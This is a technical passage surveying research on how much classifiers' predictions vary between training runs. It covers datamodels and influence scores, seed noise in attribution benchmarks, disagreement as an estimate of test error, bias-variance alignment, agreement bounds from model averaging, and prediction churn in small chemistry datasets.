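Ilyas and colleagues prove that with half-size subsets and unlimited runs, the weights of an ordinary least-squares datamodel for correct classification equal Feldman and Zhang's influence scores up to a constant factor.

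### How much of the data variance is linear

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows which part of the data variance a linear datamodel captures. Suppose each example enters the training set independently with probability $q$, and let $f$ be the output averaged over seeds. The variance of $f$ across subsets is a sum of terms for single examples, pairs, triples and so on. The best linear datamodel captures exactly the single-example terms, which add up to $q(1-q)\sum_i\theta_i^2$, where $\theta_i$ is the datamodel's weight on example $i$. The remaining variance comes from interactions between examples.

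Suppose networks classify a test photograph correctly if their training set contains at least one of two near-duplicates of it. Half-size subsets contain at least one three quarters of the time, so the variance is 0.1875. Adding either near-duplicate raises the average accuracy by 0.5, so both datamodel weights are 0.5 and the linear part of the variance is $0.25 \times (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.125$. The linear datamodel therefore explains two thirds of the data variance, and the interaction between the two near-duplicates explains the rest. The Efron–Stein bound is 0.25 because it counts an interaction between two examples twice. It is exact for a purely linear function.

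Saunshi and colleagues estimated the interaction part for 1,000 test images without fitting any datamodels. For almost half of the images, it was below 10% of the output's mean square. The mean square includes the squared average, so the interaction can be a larger share of the variance. In the near-duplicate example, it is 8% of the mean square but a third of the variance. The linear fit was worst for images close to the decision boundary, where the average margin is small.

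Near-duplicates can also hide each other. If any one of $k$ near-duplicates is enough, each matters only when the other $k-1$ are absent, so its influence is $(1-q)^{k-1}$:

| Near-duplicates | 10% subsets | 50% subsets | 70% subsets | Leaving one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |

If a test example has three near-duplicates in the training set and each network trains on a random 70% of the data, none of the three would reach Feldman and Zhang's influence threshold of 0.15, even though removing all three would flip the prediction. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that small subsets work better for finding large groups of related examples, and large subsets for finding small groups. For one test image, a datamodel estimated from 10% subsets identified near-duplicates that a datamodel estimated from 50% subsets did not.

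### Separating an example's effect from the seed

Training thousands of networks takes too much compute for most purposes, so researchers have developed attribution methods that estimate an example's effect from one or a few trained networks. The usual test is the linear datamodelling score. Researchers retrain on random subsets, average the outputs for each subset over several seeds, and compute the rank correlation between these averages and the method's predictions.

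Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much the seed distorts this test. Let $\eta$ be the seed variance divided by the data variance across subsets. With $R$ seeds per subset, the ordinary correlation shrinks by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\eta/R}} .$$

The table gives their median $\eta$ over test inputs, and the highest correlation that a perfect attribution method could then achieve.

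| Network and data | $\eta$ | Seed's share of variance | Best with 1 seed | Best with 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 77% | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 (language modelling) | 0.39 | 28% | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT, QNLI (text classification) | 0.19 | 16% | 0.92 | 0.98 |

For the image classifier, most of the variance comes from the seed, unlike in the very wide networks that Neal and colleagues trained. One reason may be that random subsets of a single dataset overlap.

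Vary and colleagues remove the distortion with as few as two seeds per subset by correcting for seed variance as in the cat example. They reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained network as a random draw from a distribution that the dataset determines. An example's influence is how that distribution changes when the example is removed. The change can be in the mean, as in Feldman and Zhang's scores, or in the variance. In a one-dimensional regression task, removing one training point shifted the mean prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs.

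Their view also explains why attribution methods, which they call "not broken, just noisy", often fail to predict the result of removing a single example. If the removal shifts the mean output by a hundredth of the standard deviation across seeds, detecting the shift at two standard errors takes about 80,000 runs with the example and as many without it. *f-INE* (2025) reports that standard influence scores are inconsistent across seeds, and redefines influence as a hypothesis test that accounts for this randomness.

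*MAGIC* (2025) instead holds the seed fixed, so any change in the output comes from the data. The result explains one particular network and includes the interaction between data and seed.

### Influence across model sizes

Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet. Each took about 50 hours on eight processors, so training them one after another would have taken about 11 years. For large language models, researchers usually measure the influence of examples in a smaller model and assume that the results hold for the larger one.

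Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry tested this assumption in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) by training language models of several sizes on ten different training distributions. The test losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated strongly with those of models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less computation. For models that used 370 times less, the correlation was weaker on two of six test sets. Ten distributions are few for estimating a correlation, and they differ far more than two random subsets of one dataset do.

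On ImageNet, Khaddaj and colleagues computed attribution scores from smaller networks and used them to predict the largest network's outputs. The linear datamodelling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even when the attribution scores came from networks 1,000 times smaller. The low starting score limits what this result shows, because a better attribution method might lose more across network sizes. They think seed noise partly explains the low starting score.

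Later results are more mixed. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used attribution scores to filter examples out of fine-tuning sets of wrong advice. Scores transferred between sizes of the Qwen 3 language model, though sometimes better in one direction than the other. A model's own scores generally worked best. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier on which sequences a small model had memorised. The classifier also predicted what larger models memorised, but less well as the size gap grew. The two largest models had only one seed each, so some of the decline could be seed noise.

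Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, estimate each example's influence from saved checkpoints instead of retraining. They define influence as how far the example's update moves the weights towards their final values in the same run. Across 18 public training runs, with six model sizes and several seeds, literary texts had more influence early in training, and scientific and technical texts had more later. This pattern concerns broad categories of text, and each run has its own final weights, so it does not show that the same individual examples matter in every run.

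## Disagreement between two networks trained on independent data

When every run puts all its probability on a single class, the prediction variance is the class-flip rate between two independent runs. For many image classifiers, this rate is close to the test error, although it doesn't have to be. Two networks that each misclassify 10% of the test images could disagree on anywhere from 0% of the images, if their mistakes are identical, to 20%. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, found that two networks trained on independent samples usually disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with the true labels, which would be about 10% in this example.

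This is a conjecture about interpolating classifiers, which fit every training example. The experiments cover neural networks, decision trees and kernel machines (which classify a new input by its similarity to the training examples).

### Predictions that behave like fresh labels

The conjecture is part of a broader claim about how such classifiers make mistakes. Nakkiran and Bansal merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two, animals and objects, and relabelled 30% of the cats in the training set as objects. They then trained a wide ResNet until it fitted all the labels, including the wrong ones. On new photographs, the network classified about 30% of cats as objects but made few such mistakes on other animals, although the training labels did not identify which animals were cats.

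The network's prediction for a new cat therefore resembled a random draw from the cats' labels in the training set, rather than always being the most common label, which was still "animal". If predictions generally behave like this, the first network's prediction and the true label are two draws from the same distribution, and a second, independent network will disagree with each equally often.

The pattern depends on the training procedure. A fully connected network, which cannot reliably tell cats from dogs, also made mistakes on images other than cats. A ResNet that stopped training early had not fitted the wrong labels, so it did not reproduce the 30% rate.

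Nakkiran and Bansal prove their conjectures, under some assumptions about the data, for the nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier copies the label of the most similar training example, so the explanation applies to it almost literally. For neural networks, they give only experimental evidence. They also warn that disagreement matches error only on average, and that the match gets worse on inputs from a different distribution.

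Nakkiran and Bansal found that many individual inputs had more disagreement than error and many others had less, and that these differences cancelled out in the average. Their data did not fit a simple model they considered, in which every input is either easy, so that all runs classify it correctly, or hard, so that every run guesses at random. Under that model, disagreement and error would match on every input. With ten classes, for example, two runs would disagree on 90% of the hard inputs and each would misclassify 90% of them.

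### Pairs of networks that share their training data

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, asked whether the two networks need separate training sets. They trained pairs of ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, with two settings each for width, batch size (the number of images per training step), initial step size, weight decay and data augmentation. They stopped training each network when it classified every training image correctly. To vary depth, they used a plainer type of convolutional network with 7, 10 or 13 layers, 128 to 384 filters per layer and batches of 100 to 300 images.

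The two networks in each pair had the same settings but differed in training data, initial weights, the order of the examples, or both data and weights. When the data differed, the two networks were trained on disjoint splits. The table gives averages over 100 ResNet18 networks, each trained on 10,000 images.

| What differs within a pair | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 0.336 | 0.348 |
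| Training data only | 0.341 | 0.354 |
| Initial weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Order of the examples only | 0.335 | 0.302 |

Jiang and colleagues found that two networks trained on the same data disagreed nearly as often as two networks with no training images in common, though they had expected networks with the same data to agree on almost everything. Across settings, the test error was usually 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement for pairs trained on different data, and 1 to 1.3 times for pairs trained on the same data.

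Disagreement also tracked the small changes in test error when width, depth or batch size was varied. It generally explained more than 85% of the variation in test error ($R^2 > 0.85$). Part of this comes from the large difference between networks trained with and without data augmentation. Within either group, $R^2$ was about 0.7.

The pattern also held on SVHN, on CIFAR-100, and on a subset of CIFAR-10 with only 2,000 training images, where the networks misclassified half or more of the test images. Fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST deviated more, but the deviation largely disappeared when Jiang and colleagues cut the training set to 2,000 digits.

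The table also roughly separates data variance from seed variance. For predicted classes, disagreement is the prediction variance, so the total is 0.348. Fixing the data and changing only the initial weights gives 0.307, or 88% of the total. Fixing the initial weights and changing only the data gives 0.354, which equals the total to within the measurement error. In Adlam and Pennington's terms, the interaction variance $V_{SR}$ is about $0.307 + 0.354 - 0.348 = 0.31$, nearly nine tenths of the total. Which images a network misclassifies therefore depends mostly on the particular combination of data and initial weights.

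### Calibration makes disagreement equal error

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by a property of the ensemble, the collection of all networks that the training procedure could produce. Let $p_k(x)$ be the share of runs that predict class $k$ for input $x$. The ensemble is calibrated if these vote shares match the true frequencies:

$$\Pr\big[Y = k \mid p_k(X) = q\big] = q$$

for every class $k$ and every share $q$. For example, among all photographs that 80% of runs classify as cats, 80% must be cats.

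If the ensemble is calibrated, expected disagreement equals expected test error. A run misclassifies an input $x$ with label $y$ with probability $1 - p_y(x)$, so the expected error is

$$1 - \mathbb{E}\big[p_Y(X)\big] = 1 - \sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{Y=k\}\,p_k(X)\big] = 1 - \sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[p_k(X)^2\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{Y=k\}$ is 1 if the label is $k$ and 0 otherwise. The last step uses calibration. Among inputs with $p_k(x) = q$, a fraction $q$ has the label $k$, so the product averages $q^2$ over these inputs. Two independent runs both predict class $k$ with probability $p_k(x)^2$, so the probability that they disagree, averaged over inputs, is also $1 - \sum_k \mathbb{E}[p_k(X)^2]$.

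Suppose 80% of runs classify a photograph as a cat and 20% classify it as a dog. Two runs disagree with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of the photographs with these vote shares are cats and 20% are dogs. A run misclassifies the cats with probability 0.2 and the dogs with probability 0.8, so its expected error is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, the same as the disagreement. The two match only on average, because the error on any single photograph is either 0.2 or 0.8.

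If only 70% of those photographs were cats, the ensemble would be overconfident. The error would rise to $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.38$, but the disagreement would stay at 0.32, because it does not depend on the labels. In the table, pairs that share their training data also have more error than disagreement.

The gap between error and disagreement cannot exceed what Jiang and colleagues call the class-aggregated calibration error. This measure groups all combinations of an input and a class by their vote share $q$ and, in each group, takes the absolute difference between $q$ and the fraction of combinations in which the class is correct. It then adds up these differences, each weighted by the number of combinations in its group divided by the number of inputs. In the overconfident example, the cat and dog shares are each off by 0.1, so the calibration error is 0.2, while the gap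 is only 0.06. The bound is loose because, in the gap, each difference is multiplied by $q$, and differences of opposite sign partly cancel.

On CIFAR-10, the calibration error was 0.04 to 0.05 for ensembles of 100 networks trained on different data and about 0.10 for ensembles whose networks differed only in initial weights or data order. The bound was three to four times the actual gap in each case, but it was larger for the pairs with the larger gap.

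Calibration is sufficient but not necessary for disagreement to match test error. Jiang and colleagues give an example with two classes, in which 10% of runs predict class 0 on half of the inputs and 20% do so on the other half. The disagreement is 0.18 on the first half and 0.32 on the second, which averages 0.25. If class 0 is correct for 25% of the first half and none of the second, the errors are 0.30 and 0.20, which also average 0.25.

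The proof concerns the average over all possible pairs of networks, but in the experiments a single pair gave a good estimate of test error. Predictions on individual images change a great deal between runs, but the networks' test error and disagreement varied by only about 0.02. Jiang and colleagues do not explain why the ensembles are well calibrated, though they mention the possibility that different initial weights lead networks to rely on different features of the same images.

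### The need for labels

The method is attractive because it estimates test error from unlabelled data. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this reasoning is circular. The proof guarantees that disagreement matches test error only if the ensemble is calibrated on the test data, and checking calibration requires labels, which could be used to measure the test error directly.

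Kirsch and Gal also point out that the proof does not require the votes to come from separately trained networks. It applies equally to two labels drawn at random from one network's output probabilities. The expected disagreement between those labels is the error rate that the probabilities imply, which equals the real error rate only if the probabilities are right. They therefore argue that expected disagreement measures overall uncertainty and does not isolate the uncertainty that comes from differences between the trained models.

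Calibration has to be checked empirically. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its test set and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. They measured calibration first on the images with the least disagreement, then gradually added images with more. Three measures of calibration error rose with disagreement on both test sets, and all were higher on CINIC-10, so calibration was least reliable where a warning about errors would be most useful.

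But the gap between test error and disagreement levelled off, and test error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the empirical regularity is real but that the calibration bound does not explain it.

After reading a draft of this criticism, Jiang and colleagues added a caveat to their paper. They concede that anyone who does not already know that calibration holds would need labelled data to check it, which defeats the purpose of the method. They maintain that it seems safe to assume calibration for test data from the training distribution.

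Jiang and colleagues' own experiments show how the method can fail on other data. They took ResNet50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on PACS, a collection of images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained both networks in a pair on the same images from one style, then tested them on all four.

| Trained on | Tested on | Test error | Disagreement |
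|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Cartoons | Art | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Art | Sketches | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Sketches | Photographs | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Photographs | Sketches | 0.72 | 0.25 |

For most combinations of styles, disagreement was a good estimate of the error even though the style had changed. In the last three rows it was far too low, because the networks often made the same mistakes. The networks trained on photographs had a disagreement of 0.25 on sketches, the same as the cartoon networks on art, so a user without labels could not tell that one pair was wrong almost three times as often as the other.

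A relation weaker than equality may hold under more of these changes. According to Eaton and colleagues' survey of related work, Baek and colleagues found cases in which the agreement between networks on shifted data is a linear function of their agreement on ordinary data. This linear relation does not by itself give the error on the shifted data.

### Bias and variance on individual images

For predicted classes, the match between disagreement and error is a statement about bias and variance. A wrong prediction is at a squared distance of 2 from the true label, so the risk under squared loss is twice the error rate. The variance is the disagreement, and the squared bias is what remains:

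$$\text{squared bias} = 2 \times \text{error} - \text{disagreement}.$$

Error and disagreement are therefore equal exactly when the squared bias equals the variance. In the CIFAR-10 pairs that differed in both data and weights, the squared bias was $0.672 - 0.348 = 0.324$, close to the variance of 0.348. For the networks that trained on photographs and classified sketches, the squared bias was 1.19 and the variance was 0.25.

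In *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, an earlier version of their study of individual images, Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023) measured how closely squared bias and variance rise together across images. They trained 20 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different initial weights and different bootstrap samples, and up to 100 networks on each of the smaller datasets. They then fitted a line to each image's log variance against its log squared bias.

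| Network | Dataset | $R^2$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 0.986 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.977 | 0.90 |

A slope of 0.9 means that when the squared bias is ten times larger, the variance is about eight times larger. On misclassified images, the squared bias exceeded the variance, so an image's variance was at most roughly equal to its squared bias whether or not the networks classified it correctly.

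The alignment appears only in large networks. Chen and colleagues trained ResNets with 8 to 110 layers on CIFAR-10 and narrowed the smallest to a single filter in its first group of layers. The alignment was absent in the smallest networks, where adding width still lowered bias and raised variance, and became clearer as the networks grew.

Calibration explains part of this. Let $h$ be a run's list of class probabilities, with mean $\bar h$ over runs. The squared bias for label $y$ is $1 - 2\bar h_y + \|\bar h\|^2$. If the ensemble is calibrated, $\bar h_y$ averages $\|\bar h\|^2$ over the labels, so the squared bias averages $1 - \|\bar h\|^2$. The variance is $\mathbb{E}\|h\|^2 - \|\bar h\|^2$, and the difference between the two is

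$$\text{squared bias} - \text{variance} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\|h\|^2 .$$

The average variance of a calibrated ensemble cannot exceed its average squared bias. The gap between them is zero if every run puts all its probability on one class, and small if every run is nearly certain.

The calculation averages over images with the same predictions, but the measured alignment holds for individual images. In the earlier example, a cat that 80% of runs classify correctly has a squared bias of 0.08 and a variance of 0.32, although both average 0.32 over cats and dogs. For two classes and an image with a definite label, the squared bias equals the variance only if the probability that runs assign to the wrong class has a standard deviation equal to its mean, which calibration does not guarantee. Chen and colleagues' other derivation, from neural collapse, treats images individually but assumes a particular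 distribution of noise in the network's internal features. For two classes, it implies that the squared bias is at most about three times the variance.

### A bound from averaging two networks

*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that certain training procedures produce models that agree, whereas the results above come from looking for regularities in measurements of trained networks. The paper studies models that predict a number and measures the disagreement $D$ as the average squared difference between the predictions of two models trained on independent samples, which is twice the prediction variance.

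Their argument compares the two models with their average, $f_{\text{mid}} = (f_1 + f_2)/2$, which nobody needs to build. Let $r_1 = f_1 - y$ and $r_2 = f_2 - y$ be the two models' errors on an example. Expanding the squares shows that

$$(r_1 - r_2)^2 = 2r_1^2 + 2r_2^2 - (r_1 + r_2)^2 .$$

The left side is $(f_1 - f_2)^2$, because $y$ cancels, and $r_1 + r_2$ is twice the error of $f_{\text{mid}}$. Writing $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_{\text{mid}}$ for the mean squared errors of the three models and averaging over examples gives the midpoint identity:

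$$D = 2e_1 + 2e_2 - 4e_{\text{mid}} .$$

For the photograph of a cat, the two models' outputs are 0.9 and 0.3 and the target is 1, so their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49. The midpoint, 0.6, has a squared error of 0.16. The identity gives $0.02 + 0.98 - 0.64 = 0.36$, which is the squared difference between 0.9 and 0.3. This is four times the amount by which the midpoint's squared error falls below the average of the two models' squared errors, so if averaging the models reduces the error only slightly, their outputs must be close.

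For neural networks, the limit on how much averaging can help comes from a larger network. Eaton and colleagues measure size by the number of hidden units, and let $R_n$ be the lowest expected squared error that any network with at most $n$ hidden units can achieve, whatever its wiring. Two networks of size $n$, placed side by side with an output that averages them, form one network of size $2n$. The midpoint's error therefore cannot be lower than $R_{2n}$. If each trained network has an error within $\varepsilon$ of $R_n$, the identity gives

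$$D \le 4(R_n + \varepsilon) - 4R_{2n} = 4\,(R_n - R_{2n} + \varepsilon).$$

Suppose the best network of size $n$ has an error of 0.050, the best network of size $2n$ has an error of 0.048, and training finds the best network exactly. The squared disagreement is then at most $4 \times 0.002 = 0.008$, so the variance is at most 0.004. The general bound, that variance cannot exceed the expected squared error, is 0.050 here.

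The bound depends on the drop in error, not its level, so if noisy labels raised the two errors to 0.500 and 0.498, the limit on the variance would still be 0.004. The bound also applies to any two near-optimal networks, even if they differ in data, seed, architecture or weights. It therefore covers data variance, seed variance and their interaction.

If the labels lie between 0 and 1, $R_n$ starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so repeatedly doubling the size can lower it by $\alpha$ or more at most $1/\alpha$ times. For some size up to about $2^{1/\alpha}$, doubling therefore lowers $R_n$ by at most $\alpha$, however hard the task is. This guarantee has little practical use by itself, since $\alpha = 0.01$ allows sizes up to $2^{100}$.

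Real learning curves are usually better behaved. Eaton and colleagues cite studies in which the error above its minimum falls as $n^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ typically between 0.05 and 0.5 for large networks. The bound then shrinks at the same rate, so making a network ten times larger divides the bound by about 3.2 if $\gamma = 0.5$, but only by 1.1 if $\gamma = 0.05$.

### Stacking and the factor of four

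The same argument works for other methods in which the average of two models belongs to a slightly larger family. The average of two regression trees of depth $d$ is a tree of depth $2d$, made by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first. Gradient boosting builds a model by adding small models one at a time, each chosen to reduce the remaining error. Eaton and colleagues prove that its disagreement falls in proportion to $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of steps, apart from a term for imperfect choices of the small models.

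Stacking trains $k$ base models independently, for example on separate parts of the data, and then combines their predictions by linear regression. Suppose two people each stack $k$ base models of their own. The midpoint of their two results is a linear combination of all $2k$ base models, so it cannot beat the best such combination. Each person's $k$ models are also a random half of the $2k$. If $\bar R_k$ is the expected error after stacking $k$ models, the midpoint identity gives

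$$\mathbb{E}[D] \le 4\,(\bar R_k - \bar R_{2k}).$$

The result holds for any base models, however they were trained, but it assumes that the regression finds the weights with the lowest expected error, as it would with unlimited data.

Models trained on independent data can agree and still be inaccurate. Eaton and colleagues describe a pool of base models in which almost all are useless and a very small fraction are perfect. If two people each stack $k$ models from this pool and $k$ is small, both will almost certainly draw only useless ones. Their errors barely change when $k$ doubles, so their results agree, but both are wrong. Accuracy improves suddenly once $k$ is large enough to include a perfect model.

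No general proof could replace the factor of four by a smaller number. To show this, Eaton and colleagues construct base models that each output the target plus an error of their own, unrelated to the target and to the other models' errors. If the target has a mean square of 1 and each error has a mean square of $\sigma^2$, then $k$ distinct models give

$$\bar R_k = \frac{\sigma^2}{k+\sigma^2}, \qquad D = \frac{2k\sigma^2}{(k+\sigma^2)^2}.$$

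With $k = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the error falls from 0.0909 to 0.0476 when $k$ doubles. The bound on disagreement is 0.173, and the actual disagreement is 0.165, which is 3.8 times the drop in error. This ratio approaches 4 as $\sigma^2$ shrinks. The construction applies to stacking, so the bound could still be loose for neural networks in practice.

### What near-optimal training leaves out

The bound for neural networks depends on the size of the training set only through $\varepsilon$, the gap between a trained network's expected error on new examples and that of the best network of its size. This gap can arise because the optimiser did not find good weights, or because a limited dataset led it to the wrong ones. Data variance comes from the second cause, so the theorem already assumes that most of it is small.

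The assumption matters because the bound multiplies $\varepsilon$ by four, as it does the drop in error. In the numerical example, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 raises the limit on the variance from 0.004 to 0.006, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 raises it to 0.024. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.046, the bound is weaker than the rule that variance cannot exceed the expected squared error.

For the image classifiers in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, $\varepsilon$ would be large. These classifiers misclassified a third of the test images after training on 10,000 photographs, and the same architecture does much better with more data. The comparison is also with the best network of any wiring, so Eaton and colleagues describe the result as being about training with architecture search. Ordinary training fixes the architecture and is not guaranteed to come close to this optimum.

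Eaton and colleagues suggest training at sizes $n$, $2n$, $4n$ and so on, estimating the errors on held-out data, and choosing a size where the learning curve is flat. This is reasonable with enough data, and it also suits anyone who wants low error for a given amount of compute. With limited data, a flat curve can be misleading, because the measured errors are not $R_n$ and $R_{2n}$. When Neal and colleagues widened networks that were already very wide, the error changed little, but the data variance levelled off well above zero. Doubling the width could not remove that variance, because the networks had too few training examples.

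## Chemistry classifiers retrained on bootstrap samples

Datasets in chemistry are often small because each label can require a laboratory experiment, so retraining on a different sample may change many predictions. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how often this happens. Their measure, cross-sample prediction churn, is the class-flip rate between two networks with different training samples. If $\hat y(x;S,R)$ is the label that a network predicts for $x$, the rate at $x$ is

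$$\Pr\big[\hat y(x;S_A,R_A) \ne \hat y(x;S_B,R_B)\big],$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are independent training sets from the same distribution and $R_A$ and $R_B$ are independent seeds. Averaging over test inputs gives the rate for a dataset.

### Ten networks for each dataset

Prastalo and Jablonka had only one dataset for each task, so they used bootstrap samples in place of fresh data. They set aside a test set, drew ten bootstrap samples from the remaining molecules, trained one network on each, and compared all 45 pairs of networks. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 units and trained for 30 epochs. For most datasets, the input was 2,048 zeros and ones recording which small chemical fragments a molecule contains.

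They started with 17 benchmarks and kept nine for the main comparison, requiring the networks to beat a classifier that always predicts the most common class by at least five percentage points.

| Dataset | Property to predict | Pool size | Accuracy | Accuracy difference between two networks | Class-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILI | Liver injury | 304 | 72.4% | 4.1 points | 16.8% |
| CYP2D6-Sub | Breakdown by a liver enzyme | 427 | 75.2% | 4.2 points | 13.3% |
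| Pgp | Blocking a protein that pumps drugs out of cells | 780 | 84.2% | 2.0 points | 10.3% |
| BACE | Blocking an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease | 968 | 77.9% | 1.8 points | 16.1% |
| TADF | A property of light-emitting molecules | 1,007 | 80.6% | 1.3 points | 12.7% |
| MOF-thermal | Heat resistance of porous crystals | 1,251 | 71.8% | 1.5 points | 21.8% |
| BBB-Martins | Passage from the blood into the brain | 1,300 | 86.7% | 1.7 points | 8.0% |
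| BBBP | Passage from the blood into the brain | 1,305 | 83.8% | 1.5 points | 8.5% |
| AMES | Causing mutations | 4,658 | 77.9% | 1.6 points | 15.2% |

Most of these changes cancel out, so they have little effect on accuracy. On BACE, two networks give different labels to about 39 of the 242 test molecules, but their accuracies differ by only about four molecules. With two classes, one network is right and the other wrong on each of the 39. If either network were equally likely to be right on each one, the expected difference would be about five molecules, or 2.1 percentage points, close to the measured 1.8. A larger test set would shrink the difference in accuracy but not the flip rate.

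The flips matter to a laboratory that uses the predictions to choose its next experiments. Prastalo and Jablonka listed the ten molecules that each network rated most likely to have the property, and on AMES the lists from two networks shared fewer than one molecule on average. When the classes were unbalanced, flips were also more common in the rarer class. On CYP2D6-Sub, 25.1% of the molecules that the enzyme breaks down changed label, compared with 8.2% of the others.

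Flip rates ranged from about half to three quarters of the networks' error rates, so disagreement would have underestimated the error on all nine datasets. One reason may be that two bootstrap samples share about 40% of the pool.

The exact rates are uncertain because the datasets are small. DILI has only 76 test molecules, so one molecule changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points. Prastalo and Jablonka give a 95% confidence interval of 15.6% to 16.7% for BACE, but this leaves out the variation between splits, and two other random splits into pool and test set gave 18.1% and 12.5%. The interval also comes from resampling the 45 pairs of networks, which are not independent because each network appears in nine of them.

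A larger pool did not clearly reduce the flip rate on BACE, which was 18.2% with a pool of 200 molecules, 15.0% with 600 and 16.1% with all 968.

### Averaging networks that share a training sample

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that have the same architecture and training data but different seeds. Prastalo and Jablonka trained each ensemble of five networks on one bootstrap sample and measured flips between ensembles trained on different samples. They also tested two methods that need less compute because they average within one training run. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training and averages 20 predictions with different units switched off. Stochastic weight averaging saves the weights after every epoch in the second half of training and uses their average.

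None of the three methods reliably reduced the flips. Compared with a single ordinary network, the changes ranged from a 22.3% fall with weight averaging on MOF-thermal to a 12.5% rise with dropout on BBB-Martins.

The variance of an average explains why. Suppose $B$ models each have variance $\sigma^2$ at an input, and every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum contains $B$ terms of $\sigma^2$ and $B(B-1)$ terms of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $B^2$ gives

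$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^B f_b\Big) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{B}.$$

Adding models shrinks only the second term. The members of a deep ensemble share their training data, so $\rho\sigma^2$ is the data variance and $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$ is the seed variance. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2022) derives the same result for networks that predict numbers, and concludes that ordinary deep ensembles miss the uncertainty from limited data.

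In the cat example, the total variance was 0.05 and the data caused four fifths of it, so $\rho = 0.8$. Averaging five seeds reduces the variance to $0.04 + 0.01/5 = 0.042$, a reduction of only 16%. If the seed had caused four fifths instead, the same ensemble would have reduced the variance to $0.01 + 0.04/5 = 0.018$, a reduction of 64%. Monte Carlo dropout and weight averaging remove even less of the seed variance, because all their predictions come from one set of initial weights.

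The chemistry results allow a rough estimate of the seed's share of the variance. Prastalo and Jablonka measured the symmetric KL divergence between two predictions, the average of the KL divergences in both directions. For small differences it is proportional to the squared difference in probability, so an ensemble of five should lower it by 0.8 times the seed's share. The ensembles lowered it by 5 to 13% on seven datasets, 23% on AMES and 45% on MOF-thermal, which puts the seed's share at about 6 to 16%, 29% and 56%. MOF-thermal is also the only dataset where the ensembles greatly reduced the flips, from 21.8% to 17.2%.

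In other networks the seed matters more. Vary and colleagues attributed 77% of the variance of a small image classifier to the seed. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that the seed contributed more than resampling the data to the uncertainty of bootstrapped networks across their deep-learning tasks. But they resampled by giving each example a random weight, so no example was left out completely. A network that can memorise its training set may fit an example with a small weight almost as well as one with a large weight, which would make the data's contribution look smaller.

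### Bagging from one pool

Bagging trains each network on its own bootstrap sample and averages the predictions. Prastalo and Jablonka found that bagging five networks cut the flip rate by 40 to 54% on every dataset. The table compares bagging with the other methods. Prastalo and Jablonka's own method, twin-bootstrap, trains two networks together.

| Dataset | One network | Deep ensemble of 5 | Bagging, 2 networks | Bagging, 5 networks | Twin-bootstrap |
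|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILI | 16.8% | 17.0% | 12.8% | 8.4% | 14.1% |
| CYP2D6-Sub | 13.3% | 13.4% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Pgp | 10.3% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| BACE | 16.1% | 15.8% | 13.4% | 9.7% | 5.7% |
| TADF | 12.7% | 12.2% | 9.6% | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| MOF-thermal | 21.8% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 11.3% | 7.7% |
| BBB-Martins | 8.0% | 7.6% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| BBBP | 8.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
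| AMES | 15.2% | 14.6% | 11.2% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

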